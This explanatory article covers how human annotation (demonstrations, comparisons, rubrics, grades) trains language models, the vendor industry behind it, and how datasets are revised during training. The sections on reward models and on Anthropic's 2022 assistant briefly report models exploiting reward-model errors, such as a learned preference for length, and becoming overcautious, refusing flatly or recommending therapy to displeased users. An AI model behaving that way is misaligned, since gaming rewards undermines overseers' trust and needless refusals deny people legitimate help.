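# How human data annotation shapes AI models, and why researchers misjudge its contribution

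## What is data annotation, and where does it enter a model's training?

In data annotation, people make judgements or write text that is used to train or test a machine-learning model. For much of the field's history, an annotation was a short label, such as the word "cat" for a photograph. People who annotate data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do more varied work. They write whole answers, choose between a model's answers, draw up checklists and grade results. The term "annotator" covers all of these people, from hospital consultants to crowdworkers paid by the task. Developers hire some annotators directly and reach others through vendors, companies that recruit annotators and sell the data they produce.

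Annotation comes fairly late in a model's training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of existing text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on what comes after pretraining, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" The later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant, and most of the annotation described below enters there.

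### One request, five kinds of annotation

Suppose a user writes that they have taken sertraline, a common antidepressant, for six months, feel fine, and want to know whether they can just stop. (Stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and irritability, so doctors usually lower the dose in steps.) People may produce five kinds of annotation for a request like this.

Annotators may write the answer themselves, which is called a demonstration. Here, it would warn the user against stopping the drug abruptly, describe the symptoms, and refer them to whoever prescribed it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose methods it reused for ChatGPT with slight changes. OpenAI chose 40 contractors through a screening test, and the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, the texts that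 a model responds to.

An annotator can also compare two answers that a model has already written. Suppose answer A warns against stopping the drug suddenly, lists the symptoms and recommends talking to the prescriber. Answer B is warmer. It congratulates the user, asks why they want to stop, mentions that some people feel dizzy for a few days, and adds that someone who feels fine probably no longer needs the drug. The annotator picks A, and that choice, stored with both answers, is a piece of preference data. It records only that the annotator preferred A to B, and both answers could be wrong. Early work at Anthropic recorded such choices on an eight-point scale without ties, but training used only which answer was preferred, not how strongly. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course that comparisons are attractive because people can reliably pick the better of two answers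 long before they can write one as good themselves.

A rubric lists in advance what a good answer has to do. A doctor might write four criteria for the sertraline question and give each a weight. The weights below come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by the vendor Scale AI. In that study, a "pitfall" is an error that the answer has to avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
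|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against stopping without the prescriber (essential) | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Names likely symptoms of stopping (important) | 0.7 | met | met |
| Asks why the user wants to stop (optional) | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids treating "I feel fine" as proof that the drug is unnecessary (pitfall) | 0.9 | met | not met |

An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Answer A gets 2.6/2.9, or 0.90, and answer B gets 1.0/2.9, or 0.34. With equal weights the scores would be 0.75 and 0.50, so whoever sets the weights decides how much a friendly question can make up for dangerous advice. Real rubrics are usually longer. For the dataset in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), the vendor Surge AI wrote 10 to 40 criteria per prompt.

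A grade is a person's mark for a single answer or result. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the investment firm Vanguard on a model that rewrites users' questions into better search queries. The team's specialists marked about 100 rewrites 0, 1 or 2, according to whether the documents the search returned answered the question, and explained each mark.

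Annotators also write prompts meant to make the model fail. In the sertraline case, the user might mention early in a conversation that they relapsed the last time they stopped, then six messages later ask about stopping again. A model that has lost track of the relapse would give advice that doesn't suit this user. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected such prompts at Meta. In the multi-turn part of the project, annotators chatted with a model and then gave it a last instruction. The team kept a prompt only if the model's final answer failed to follow an instruction.

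### From annotations to behaviour

InstructGPT's post-training had three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations written by annotators. It is trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The target is therefore the annotator's exact wording. If many demonstrations open with a kind word before a warning, the model becomes more likely to open that way too. However, the training data at this stage includes no answers marked as bad.

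Comparisons fill that gap in the second stage. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model and add a small output layer, so that it produces a single number for any prompt and answer. This copy is the reward model. Developers fit it to the annotators' choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left side is the predicted probability that an annotator picks A over B. On the right side, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.368 ≈ 0.731, or about a 73% chance that an annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores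 of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

Developers train the reward model by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded pairs. If the model scores response A higher than response B by 1, an annotator's choice of A adds a loss of 0.31 and a choice of B adds 1.31. The choice of B also pushes the scores about 2.7 times as hard as the choice of A. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the gap between the scores settles near 1, so the gap reflects how the annotators split.

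Annotators take no direct part in the third stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, none with human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and hard optimisation amplifies its errors, developers subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a constant β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. A familiar example of such an error is length. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and the model learns to write them. The second and third stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They greatly extend the reach of human annotation, since comparisons on some 33,000 prompts gave InstructGPT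 a reward model that could score answers no person had read.

There is less agreement about what an annotator's choice represents than about the arithmetic applied to it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a designer who disagrees can overrule them. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community accepts. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. A click on answer A looks the same in each role, but the roles call for different people and different instructions. For example, a pharmacist can give good evidence about withdrawal symptoms but has no special authority to decide how blunt a chatbot should be.

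Training recipes have become more elaborate since 2022. Direct preference optimization trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, most of them generated by other models, then about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training, and several developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. Automatic checking works for arithmetic and for code that has to run, but it can't determine whether advice about sertraline is sound, so a person or another model still has to judge it.

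### Where people remain in AI feedback and rubric scoring

In AI feedback, a model makes the judgement in place of a person, usually following written principles. Much of its appeal is that it is cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a strong model costs under a cent. The best-known version is Anthropic's constitutional AI. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles written by people, called the "constitution", and developers fine-tune on the revisions. A model then picks the better of two answers by those principles, and its choices replace human preference data. By applying one principle about patient safety, a model could judge thousands of comparisons like the one between A and B without an annotator looking at any of them.

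As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but with little bias, and AI preference data as consistent but more biased. For example, a tired annotator makes occasional mistakes in no particular direction, while a model that favours cheerful answers will favour them every time. Academic studies often find that AI preferences work about as well as human ones, yet frontier developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Little of that data is public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it gives them one.

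In rubric scoring, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. People may write the criteria, or a model may write them from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues compared these options on HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians. Training with human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%. Model-written rubrics gave 35.9% when the model had reference answers and 32.0% when it had none. The first two scores are nearly equal, so a model can write the criteria if it has reference answers. The lower score without them suggests that training still needs expertise, either in the rubrics or in the reference answers, and the test itself used physicians' rubrics to score all three versions.

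People also check the judge model. Mehta et al. report that at Surge AI, the person who writes a criterion grades a reference answer by hand and checks whether the judge agrees. That person then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion for a poem was "avoid alliteration", and the judge marked down the phrase "his heart", so the writer had to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. Surge sells this kind of work, but the procedure is easy to understand and copy. He et al. also used human grades to train the judge itself, and used a small set of expert rubrics to train a second model to write rubrics in bulk.

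The prompts on which a model fails matter here because a common algorithm learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. It samples a group of answers and compares each reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if all the rewards are equal. For a pass-or-fail reward, Bansal and colleagues give the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that an answer passes and G is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, that is 43% for a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and 66% for an easy one with p = 0.95. Useful prompts lie between these, where the model fails often but sometimes succeeds. Partial credit makes many of the hard prompts useful too, because eight failed answers seldom miss exactly the same criteria.

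### What "contribution" means

Here, the contribution of a set of annotations means how the model's behaviour would change if the annotations had been different. Suppose annotators had picked the warm but careless answer B in every such pair. If the finished model would then tell people they can stop their medicine, the comparisons contributed a great deal to its advice. If it would still tell them to ask their prescriber, because the pretraining text contains many leaflets with the same warning, the comparisons contributed little to that advice, however carefully they were made.

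How much annotations contribute to a model depends on the alternative they are compared with. The alternative could be no annotations, annotations from other people under other guidelines, or AI judgements. The work of a thousand doctors could matter enormously compared with no annotations, but hardly at all compared with AI judgements if an AI would have made the same choices. Contributions also don't have to add up to 100%, because a behaviour can depend on pretraining and annotations together. For example, InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data, which depended on both.

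Annotation's effect on a model is separate from its volume and its cost. The hundred or so grades at Vanguard became a rubric which, combined with an automatic measure of search quality, supplied the reward for a training set of 79,000 questions. Lambert describes a fairly small contract for preference data, about $500,000, in which the buyer expects to discard much of the early batches. Lambert also thinks millions of dollars are probably spent on data that never reaches a final model.

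Ouyang and colleagues made two comparisons that come close to measuring what annotation contributed. The first was between the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3, a model of the same size and design without the human data. People preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. In the second, versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, won only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively, against a version fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations. Most of the judges were the contractors whose preferences InstructGPT was trained to match, although a separate group who had produced no training data favoured it at about the same rate. Neither comparison changed the annotators or their guidelines while keeping the rest fixed, so neither shows how much of the result was due to those 40 people and how much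 any competent group would have produced.

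## Who labels the data, and how is the work divided among companies and countries?

OpenAI found its 40 InstructGPT contractors on Upwork, a site for freelancers, and through the vendor Scale AI. By August 2026, one vendor, Mercor of San Francisco, said it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026).

A few developers place most of the orders, and vendors sometimes subcontract some of the work. The annotators are mostly independent contractors who work from home, and they usually don't know whose model they are training.

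### The vendors

Most vendors started in another line of business and brought a list of people with them. *Feeding the machine*, a late 2025 report in The Verge, traces the origins of the main ones. An encyclopedia entry, *Surge AI*, names that company's smaller platforms.

| Vendor | Earlier business | Names that annotators meet |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Labels for self-driving cars and online shops | Remotasks, Outlier |
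| Surge AI | None; it began with data labelling in 2020 | Data Annotation Tech, Task Up, Get Hybrid |
| Mercor | Recruiting software engineers | Mercor |
| Turing | Staffing agency | Turing |
| Handshake | Job site for students and graduates | Handshake AI |
| Labelbox | Annotation software | Alignerr |

Outsourcing firms such as Invisible Technologies and Pareto have also moved into selling training data. Invisible used to pass errands to assistants overseas, and Pareto hired out executive assistants in the Philippines.

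Vendors also buy labor from one another. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, then a recruiting firm, for 1,200 software engineers to produce coding data. That put two companies between the developer and the person writing the code. When the engineers complained about missing pay, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to sell to developers directly. Mercor now uses intermediaries itself, recruiting some of its annotators through job advertisements that other firms post.

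Data annotation has far fewer buyers than sellers. About five companies account for the vast majority of spending, and each uses several vendors. Relying on so few clients makes vendors fragile. Appen, an Australian company, earned 80% of its revenue from five clients. Its market value fell from $4.3 billion in August 2020 to under $130 million in late 2025.

### One task, many hands

For an investigation that The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026, Dzieza (2026), in *You Could Be Next*, interviewed more than 30 annotators. Each did one job in a longer sequence. Applied to the sertraline question from the previous section, the jobs they described would run roughly like this:

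1. A developer finds that its model gives poor advice about medicines and orders data from a vendor, which recruits doctors and pharmacists.
2. An annotator writes the prompt. Some developers accept only "stumpers", prompts that make their model fail, so the annotator keeps trying variants until the model forgets the user's relapse.
3. An annotator writes the rubric: the answer must advise against stopping without the prescriber, name the likely symptoms, and so on.
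4. A reviewer grades the rubric itself, and might object that "names the likely symptoms" doesn't say how many.
5. Someone writes the "golden output", an ideal answer that meets every criterion.
6. Someone explains each step towards that answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. This is a "reasoning trace", which the model can follow when it meets a similar task.
7. Graders score the chatbot's answers against the rubric.

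The batch then goes to the developer, and work often stops while the developer's team looks at what the data did to the model.

Vendors don't always divide the work so finely. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a writer he calls Katya, joined a Mercor project on which hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, the ideal answer and the checklist. A task took several hours, and other annotators then reviewed it. At the other extreme, in what Mercor calls world-building, a team of consultants or lawyers role-plays as a team from its own profession, with email accounts and calendars, and produces a hundred or more documents for an invented project, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, along with rubrics and golden answers. One annotator saw a reference to one such world, "Management Consulting World No. 133".

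According to *Feeding the machine*, people often spend ten hours or more on a single rubric, and developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a training run. If a developer orders 20,000 rubrics at ten hours each, the rubrics alone take 200,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 100 people. At $45 an hour, that costs $9 million before the vendor's share.

Dividing the work like this makes it harder to say whose judgement the model has learned. If the finished model sends the sertraline user back to the prescriber, several people contributed to that answer: the prompt writer chose the case, the rubric writer set the weights, the reviewer may have tightened a criterion, and the grader decided what counted as meeting it. To find out how much the choice of annotators matters, a developer would have to decide which of these people to replace.

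### What each party can see

Of everyone involved, annotators know the least about what they are working on. Managers refer to projects by codenames and to the developer as "the client". An annotator who works out who the client is isn't allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets people describe their work only in general terms, as providing expertise in some field to "a top AI lab". Annotators are so afraid of breaking these rules that they disguise even the codenames on public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe", for example. A former tutor whom Dzieza calls Ernest listened to slowed-down recordings and marked, to the millisecond, when people started and stopped speaking. He assumed he was helping a chatbot converse more naturally, but he had no way to check.

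Vendors know who their clients are but often don't know what the clients plan. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that developers "want to keep us in the dark". Sometimes the developers are comparing prices or don't yet know what data they need.

Developers know the plan and can measure the data's effect on the model, but the vendor recruits and interviews the annotators and tracks their hours. A researcher who opens a delivered file can read the rubric but may have little idea who wrote it or how rushed they were.

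Developers have a commercial reason for the secrecy, because a rival that learned of a large order for chemistry data could infer that the developer's model is weak at chemistry. The secrecy mostly hurts annotators. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, argues that people who can't prove what they have done can't ask to be paid for their experience. He calls the secrecy a form of pricing power for the developers.

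### Which work goes where, and at what pay

In the older pattern, companies sent simple work to poorer countries. Scale organised hundreds of thousands of people around the world, many of whom drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. Some early chatbot work also went to poorer countries. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that annotators in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm, which OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour. InstructGPT's contractors did more skilled work, but few of them were American. Of the 19 who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and Colombia and India were among the countries with one respondent each.

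China had a domestic version of this. Initium Media's *教會機器認識蘋果之後，縣城「寶媽」被 AI 拋棄* (2026) describes a poverty-relief programme that took labelling to county towns in central and western China, where data companies hired women whose family duties kept them at home. That work is now disappearing as the industry's needs change, and Chinese companies are recruiting professionals instead. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that Alibaba's platform Siriser and ByteDance's platform Xpert pay teachers, engineers, architects and writers 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) per task. A task, such as drafting legal advice or assessing whether a company is profitable, can take hours. The platforms keep broad rights to reuse the result.

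In the United States, the best pay goes to people with scarce expertise. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge, Scale and Turing pay some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors hundreds of dollars an hour. The highest figure in circulation comes from an Advisor Perspectives headline, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Most people earn far less. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting work from $45 an hour, and Surge has paid around $30. Mercor paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag the contents of Instagram videos for Meta. In November 2025 it ended that project and invited them to a new one, which paid $16 an hour for the same work.

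These figures mix take-home pay, advertised rates and piece rates from different years, so only the large gaps between them are meaningful. Rich countries also supply workers for basic tasks, and poorer countries also supply experts. People in California did basic work, tagging videos, for less than the state's minimum wage, and Uber has been preparing to offer annotation to its American drivers for when they aren't driving. A Chinese architect may earn less for a whole task than an American copywriter earns in two hours. Pay seems to depend mainly on how many other people could do the job, and hiring across borders increases that number. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, points out that Uber drivers could organise because they have to be in a particular city. If data workers tried to organise, companies could recruit somewhere cheaper.

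Some annotation is hard to move to another country because it requires local cultural knowledge. One advertisement that Dzieza found asked for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor", and few people in Nairobi have that expertise. But vendors don't always match annotators to users. Katya's second project was to evaluate a chatbot's conversations, including its tone, with users who were apparently practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Those users' own sense of good manners could affect the evaluations only if an annotator happened to share it.

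### The money

Mercor's finances are better known than its rivals' because reporters obtained some of its documents. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding tools. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

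Mercor's reported revenue overstates what the company keeps, because it is the total that customers pay for data, out of which Mercor pays the experts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's finances, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds, which would be some $410 million for the half-year. The gross margin in the second quarter was 33%. The Kenyan annotators took home a far smaller share of OpenAI's payments to Sama, 11 to 16%, although those payments also had to cover managers, offices and taxes.

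*AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports Mercor's statement that it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. This figure is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it means that Mercor was taking in about $167 million a month by the summer, not that it had ever earned $2 billion in a year. The daily payments to contractors are consistent with this, since $4 million a day spread over 30,000 people is about $133 each, or about three hours' work at $45 an hour. *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* (TrustList) reports that investors have since valued the company at twice what it was worth in October 2025.

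Mercor is still a small part of the industry. *Feeding the machine* puts developers' spending on human data in 2025 at more than $10 billion, a rough estimate from investors and insiders. The growth figure above implies that Mercor's revenue that year was about $361 million, under 4% of the total. Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale $870 million. Much of the detailed reporting on annotators' conditions is about Mercor and may not describe the other companies well, though Dzieza found intermittent work, secrecy and sudden dismissals across the industry.

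China's own vendors are also growing quickly. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was in talks in September for an investment that would value it at $2.5 billion. Sellers there quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of what a user did in an app, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete recording of someone doing a piece of work. At those prices, buyers have started to check what they get. Some run ablations, in which they train with and without a batch of data and compare the results. This measures what the batch contributed much more directly than its price does. These buyers have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be poor.

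### When rival developers share a vendor

Developers worry about sharing vendors with their competitors and have acted on that worry at least twice. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Rival developers left Scale because they no longer trusted it to be neutral, and demand at Handshake, a competing vendor, tripled overnight. Some customers later returned, and by September Scale said it was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

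In the second case, a group known as Lapsus$ claimed on March 30, 2026, to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, reports that the data allegedly included annotators' personal details, video interviews with experts, source code and other company secrets. The asking price was reportedly $1 million, without exclusive rights. That was less than one day's pay for Mercor's contractors, who were then earning over $1.5 million a day in total. Outsiders don't know how much annotated data was in the files, so a buyer might have got many months of the contractors' work or very little of it.

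Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days of the breach, reportedly out of concern that the theft had exposed how developers train their models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports that the pause was still in force in July, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) treats Meta as a customer lost to the breach. Mercor kept growing anyway. A breach at a shared vendor can expose the plans of several competing developers at once, even if their own computers are secure.

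American vendors also sell to Chinese developers. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes report of August 5, 2026, summarised in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. The figure is uncertain because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If it is right, it equals at most about 5% of what *Feeding the machine* estimated developers were spending in 2025. The vendor AfterQuery reportedly gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* notes that investors valued AfterQuery at $300 million in April 2026 and, by press accounts, at $3.2 billion in September.

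Chinese labs bring in a small but disputed share of Mercor's revenue. Forbes put it at about 2% in the second quarter. In early December Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients and said they bring in less than 1%, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. The two percentages may cover different periods. The founders of Micro1 and Scale had criticised the sales, and Foody denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Mercor is planning an office in Asia, partly to find more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

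The vendors sell both annotation and products built on it. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* covers an investigation that the newsletter ChinaTalk published on November 11. The investigation connects nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, to Chinese labs, with evidence of varying strength. Some of the trade is in reinforcement learning environments, which give a model tasks in a simulated workplace and feedback on how it did. In a September guide, Mercor said its specialists had prepared 1,928 such tasks to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. This is a vendor's own demonstration, but it suggests that a fairly small amount of specialist work can noticeably change what a model can do.

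Shared vendors could plausibly give rival models the same norms. Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, and ChinaTalk found that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. If two developers train on the same rubrics, both models are rewarded for the same idea of a good answer, including a particular doctor's judgment of what was optional. Even developers with different vendors may be hiring the same people, since annotators waiting for work at Mercor sign up with Handshake, Micro1 and Alignerr.

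None of this reporting compares how the resulting models behave. The sales it describes in most detail are of coding tasks, where a program often determines what counts as success and a vendor's taste has less influence. Large developers also order much of their data to their own specifications. Even if two models refused the same requests in the same tone, a common vendor would be only one possible cause. Both models would have been pretrained on much of the same web text, and the developer of one may have trained it on the other's answers, as Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek of doing with Claude.

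## How is a dataset revised while the model is being trained?

Annotators compare answers written by the model being trained. Training on their judgements changes the model's answers, so some of those judgements concern things it no longer does. Developers therefore collect annotations in rounds. They train the model, have annotators compare the new model's answers, and train again. Between rounds, they often change the guidelines, the written instructions that tell annotators what counts as a good answer.

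### Why comparisons go out of date

In a first batch on the sertraline question, many of the losing answers might leave out the warning about stopping suddenly. The reward model then learns to score any answer with a warning highly. After a round of reinforcement learning, nearly every answer has a warning, and the answers differ in whether it is clear or frightens the user with fifteen symptoms. The reward model was trained on almost no pairs like this, so its scores for them are close to guesses, and training pushes the model towards whichever answers happen to score high. The usual solution is to collect on-policy data, meaning annotations of answers from the model now in training (the "policy" in reinforcement learning).

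How much it helps to collect new labels during training depends on the task. OpenAI was already doing this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), training a reward model at the start and retraining it 19 times during the run. When a fraction t of the run was over, annotators had supplied 1 − (1 − t)² of the additional labels, so three-quarters of them were in by the halfway point. The new labels were important for summarising text but not for simpler style tasks, perhaps because a style is easy to recognise whichever model wrote the sentence.

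Adding newer data usually also makes a dataset larger, so the effect of the data being newer is hard to isolate. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that kept the amount of data fixed. The team trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the project's first model, and another on the same number, drawn equally from that set and from two sets collected later with better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The better models may not fully explain this preference, since the pool of crowdworkers also changed, and the team thought the workers' output had probably improved in quality.

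Figures from Meta show how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Through the autumn of 2024, the team retrained its reward model as each batch of comparisons came in, and tested every version of the reward model on every batch. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the reward model and the annotators picked the same answer, where guessing would score 50%.

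| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

These annotators were reading finished conversations. On a second set, where they chatted with the character themselves, the September reward model scored between 50% and 51% on all three later batches, about what guessing would give. Meta deliberately kept its guidelines nearly constant, so changes in the instructions probably explain little of the drop. The September column is more reassuring, because accuracy on that oldest batch barely moved as new data came in. The old comparisons were still consistent with the new ones, though they were little help in judging the later batches.

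Prompts also become outdated. Nie et al. trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and one on prompts from conversations with earlier versions, and gave each model to a random group of users. Among people who used the characters at all, the newer prompts raised use by 10.6%.

### One cycle, from the buyer's side

Suppose a developer wants its model to handle a harder request, such as one for a week-by-week schedule for coming off sertraline without seeing a doctor. The developer drafts guidelines for when to refuse. It then runs a pilot, in which a few annotators and the developer's own staff judge the same set of perhaps a hundred pairs of answers. In calibration, the two groups discuss the pairs they disagreed on, and the developer rewrites whatever was unclear in the guidelines. The first full batch starts only after this.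 The developer trains the model on that batch, evaluates it and may find that it now refuses to explain what tapering is. If so, the developer adds a paragraph to the guidelines before starting the next batch.

Calibration is the easiest step to get wrong, because bad instructions and careless annotators produce similar-looking data. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, imagine a research group whose only instruction is to "represent a good output from a chatbot". Even the most diligent annotator can only guess what the group means. Because the annotators did the visible work, the group may well blame them and hire others, who will be just as confused. Zhu and Rzeszotarski argue this without measuring it, but their argument gives developers good reason to check the task before replacing the annotators.

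Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook quoted above, describes his experience of buying data this way in Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*. The buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, which are long documents covering many corner cases. For subjects in demand, such as mathematics and coding, the buyer has to book annotators weeks ahead. The data then arrives in weekly batches. In the $500,000 contract mentioned earlier, Lambert expects the early batches to be largely discarded, but the buyer uses them to narrow down its goals and methods.

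In Lambert's own example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, bought preference data to be delivered over six weeks. The first weeks were for calibration, and the team hoped to see the data improving its model by week four or five. That is about as early as they could expect. If training and evaluation take two weeks, the team learns from the first batch at the end of week three, halfway through the contract.

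The Hugging Face team never saw the improvement, because it was working with human preferences for the first time and didn't have the training setup to get meaningful gains on its evaluations. Vendors schedule annotators much as laboratories schedule their computing clusters, so a buyer can't always postpone a batch. In the last weeks, the team had to collect comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. The case shows that on-policy data is only as useful as the model that supplies the answers, though a single purchase by newcomers doesn't show that such data is worthless.

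### Anthropic and Meta, 2022 to 2024

The best-documented cycles are now history, but they show what developers did with old data when new data arrived.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected helpfulness comparisons for their 2022 assistant in three stages. Annotators made 44,000 comparisons with the first model. They made another 52,000 with a system that wrote several answers, usually 16, and used an early reward model to choose which to show. The last 22,000 came from models trained with RLHF, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. For each replacement, the team mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new assistant. They kept several versions of the assistant in use at once, because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied and they wanted variety in the data. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and the final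 reward model's agreement with annotators on held-out pairs fell from 74% for the first stage to 70% for the second and 67% for the third.

The team also found a flaw in the instructions, but only after training. To test safety, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the *more* harmful of its two answers. The data therefore contained many bad answers to sensitive requests and few thoughtful ones, and a flat refusal was enough to earn a good score. At one point the assistant was recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Asking for the less harmful answer sometimes confused crowdworkers who were trying to provoke harm, and they made errors. The team partly fixed the model's excessive caution by training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts, and planned to have annotators choose the best answer in future. The third stage included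 no safety comparisons, so all the annotators' judgments about refusals concerned answers from older systems.

Meta worked on a much larger scale a year later. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators delivered 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model on this data. Because the batches grew so quickly, the last seven weeks supplied 80% of the data, so simply pooling all the batches gave more weight to recent judgements. Meta asked annotators for simple prompts at first and harder ones later.

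The later labels were also less informative. As the model improved, annotators much more often marked one answer as only negligibly better, or said they were unsure. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators on 81% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% of the near-ties. A developer presumably pays about as much for a near-tie as for a clear choice, so each dollar buys less useful training data as the model improves.

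Llama 2's developers also found a drawback to training only on new answers. When they trained the third version solely on the second version's best answers, it got worse at composing rhymes. They trained later versions on the best answers from every earlier round and reported that this solved the problem.

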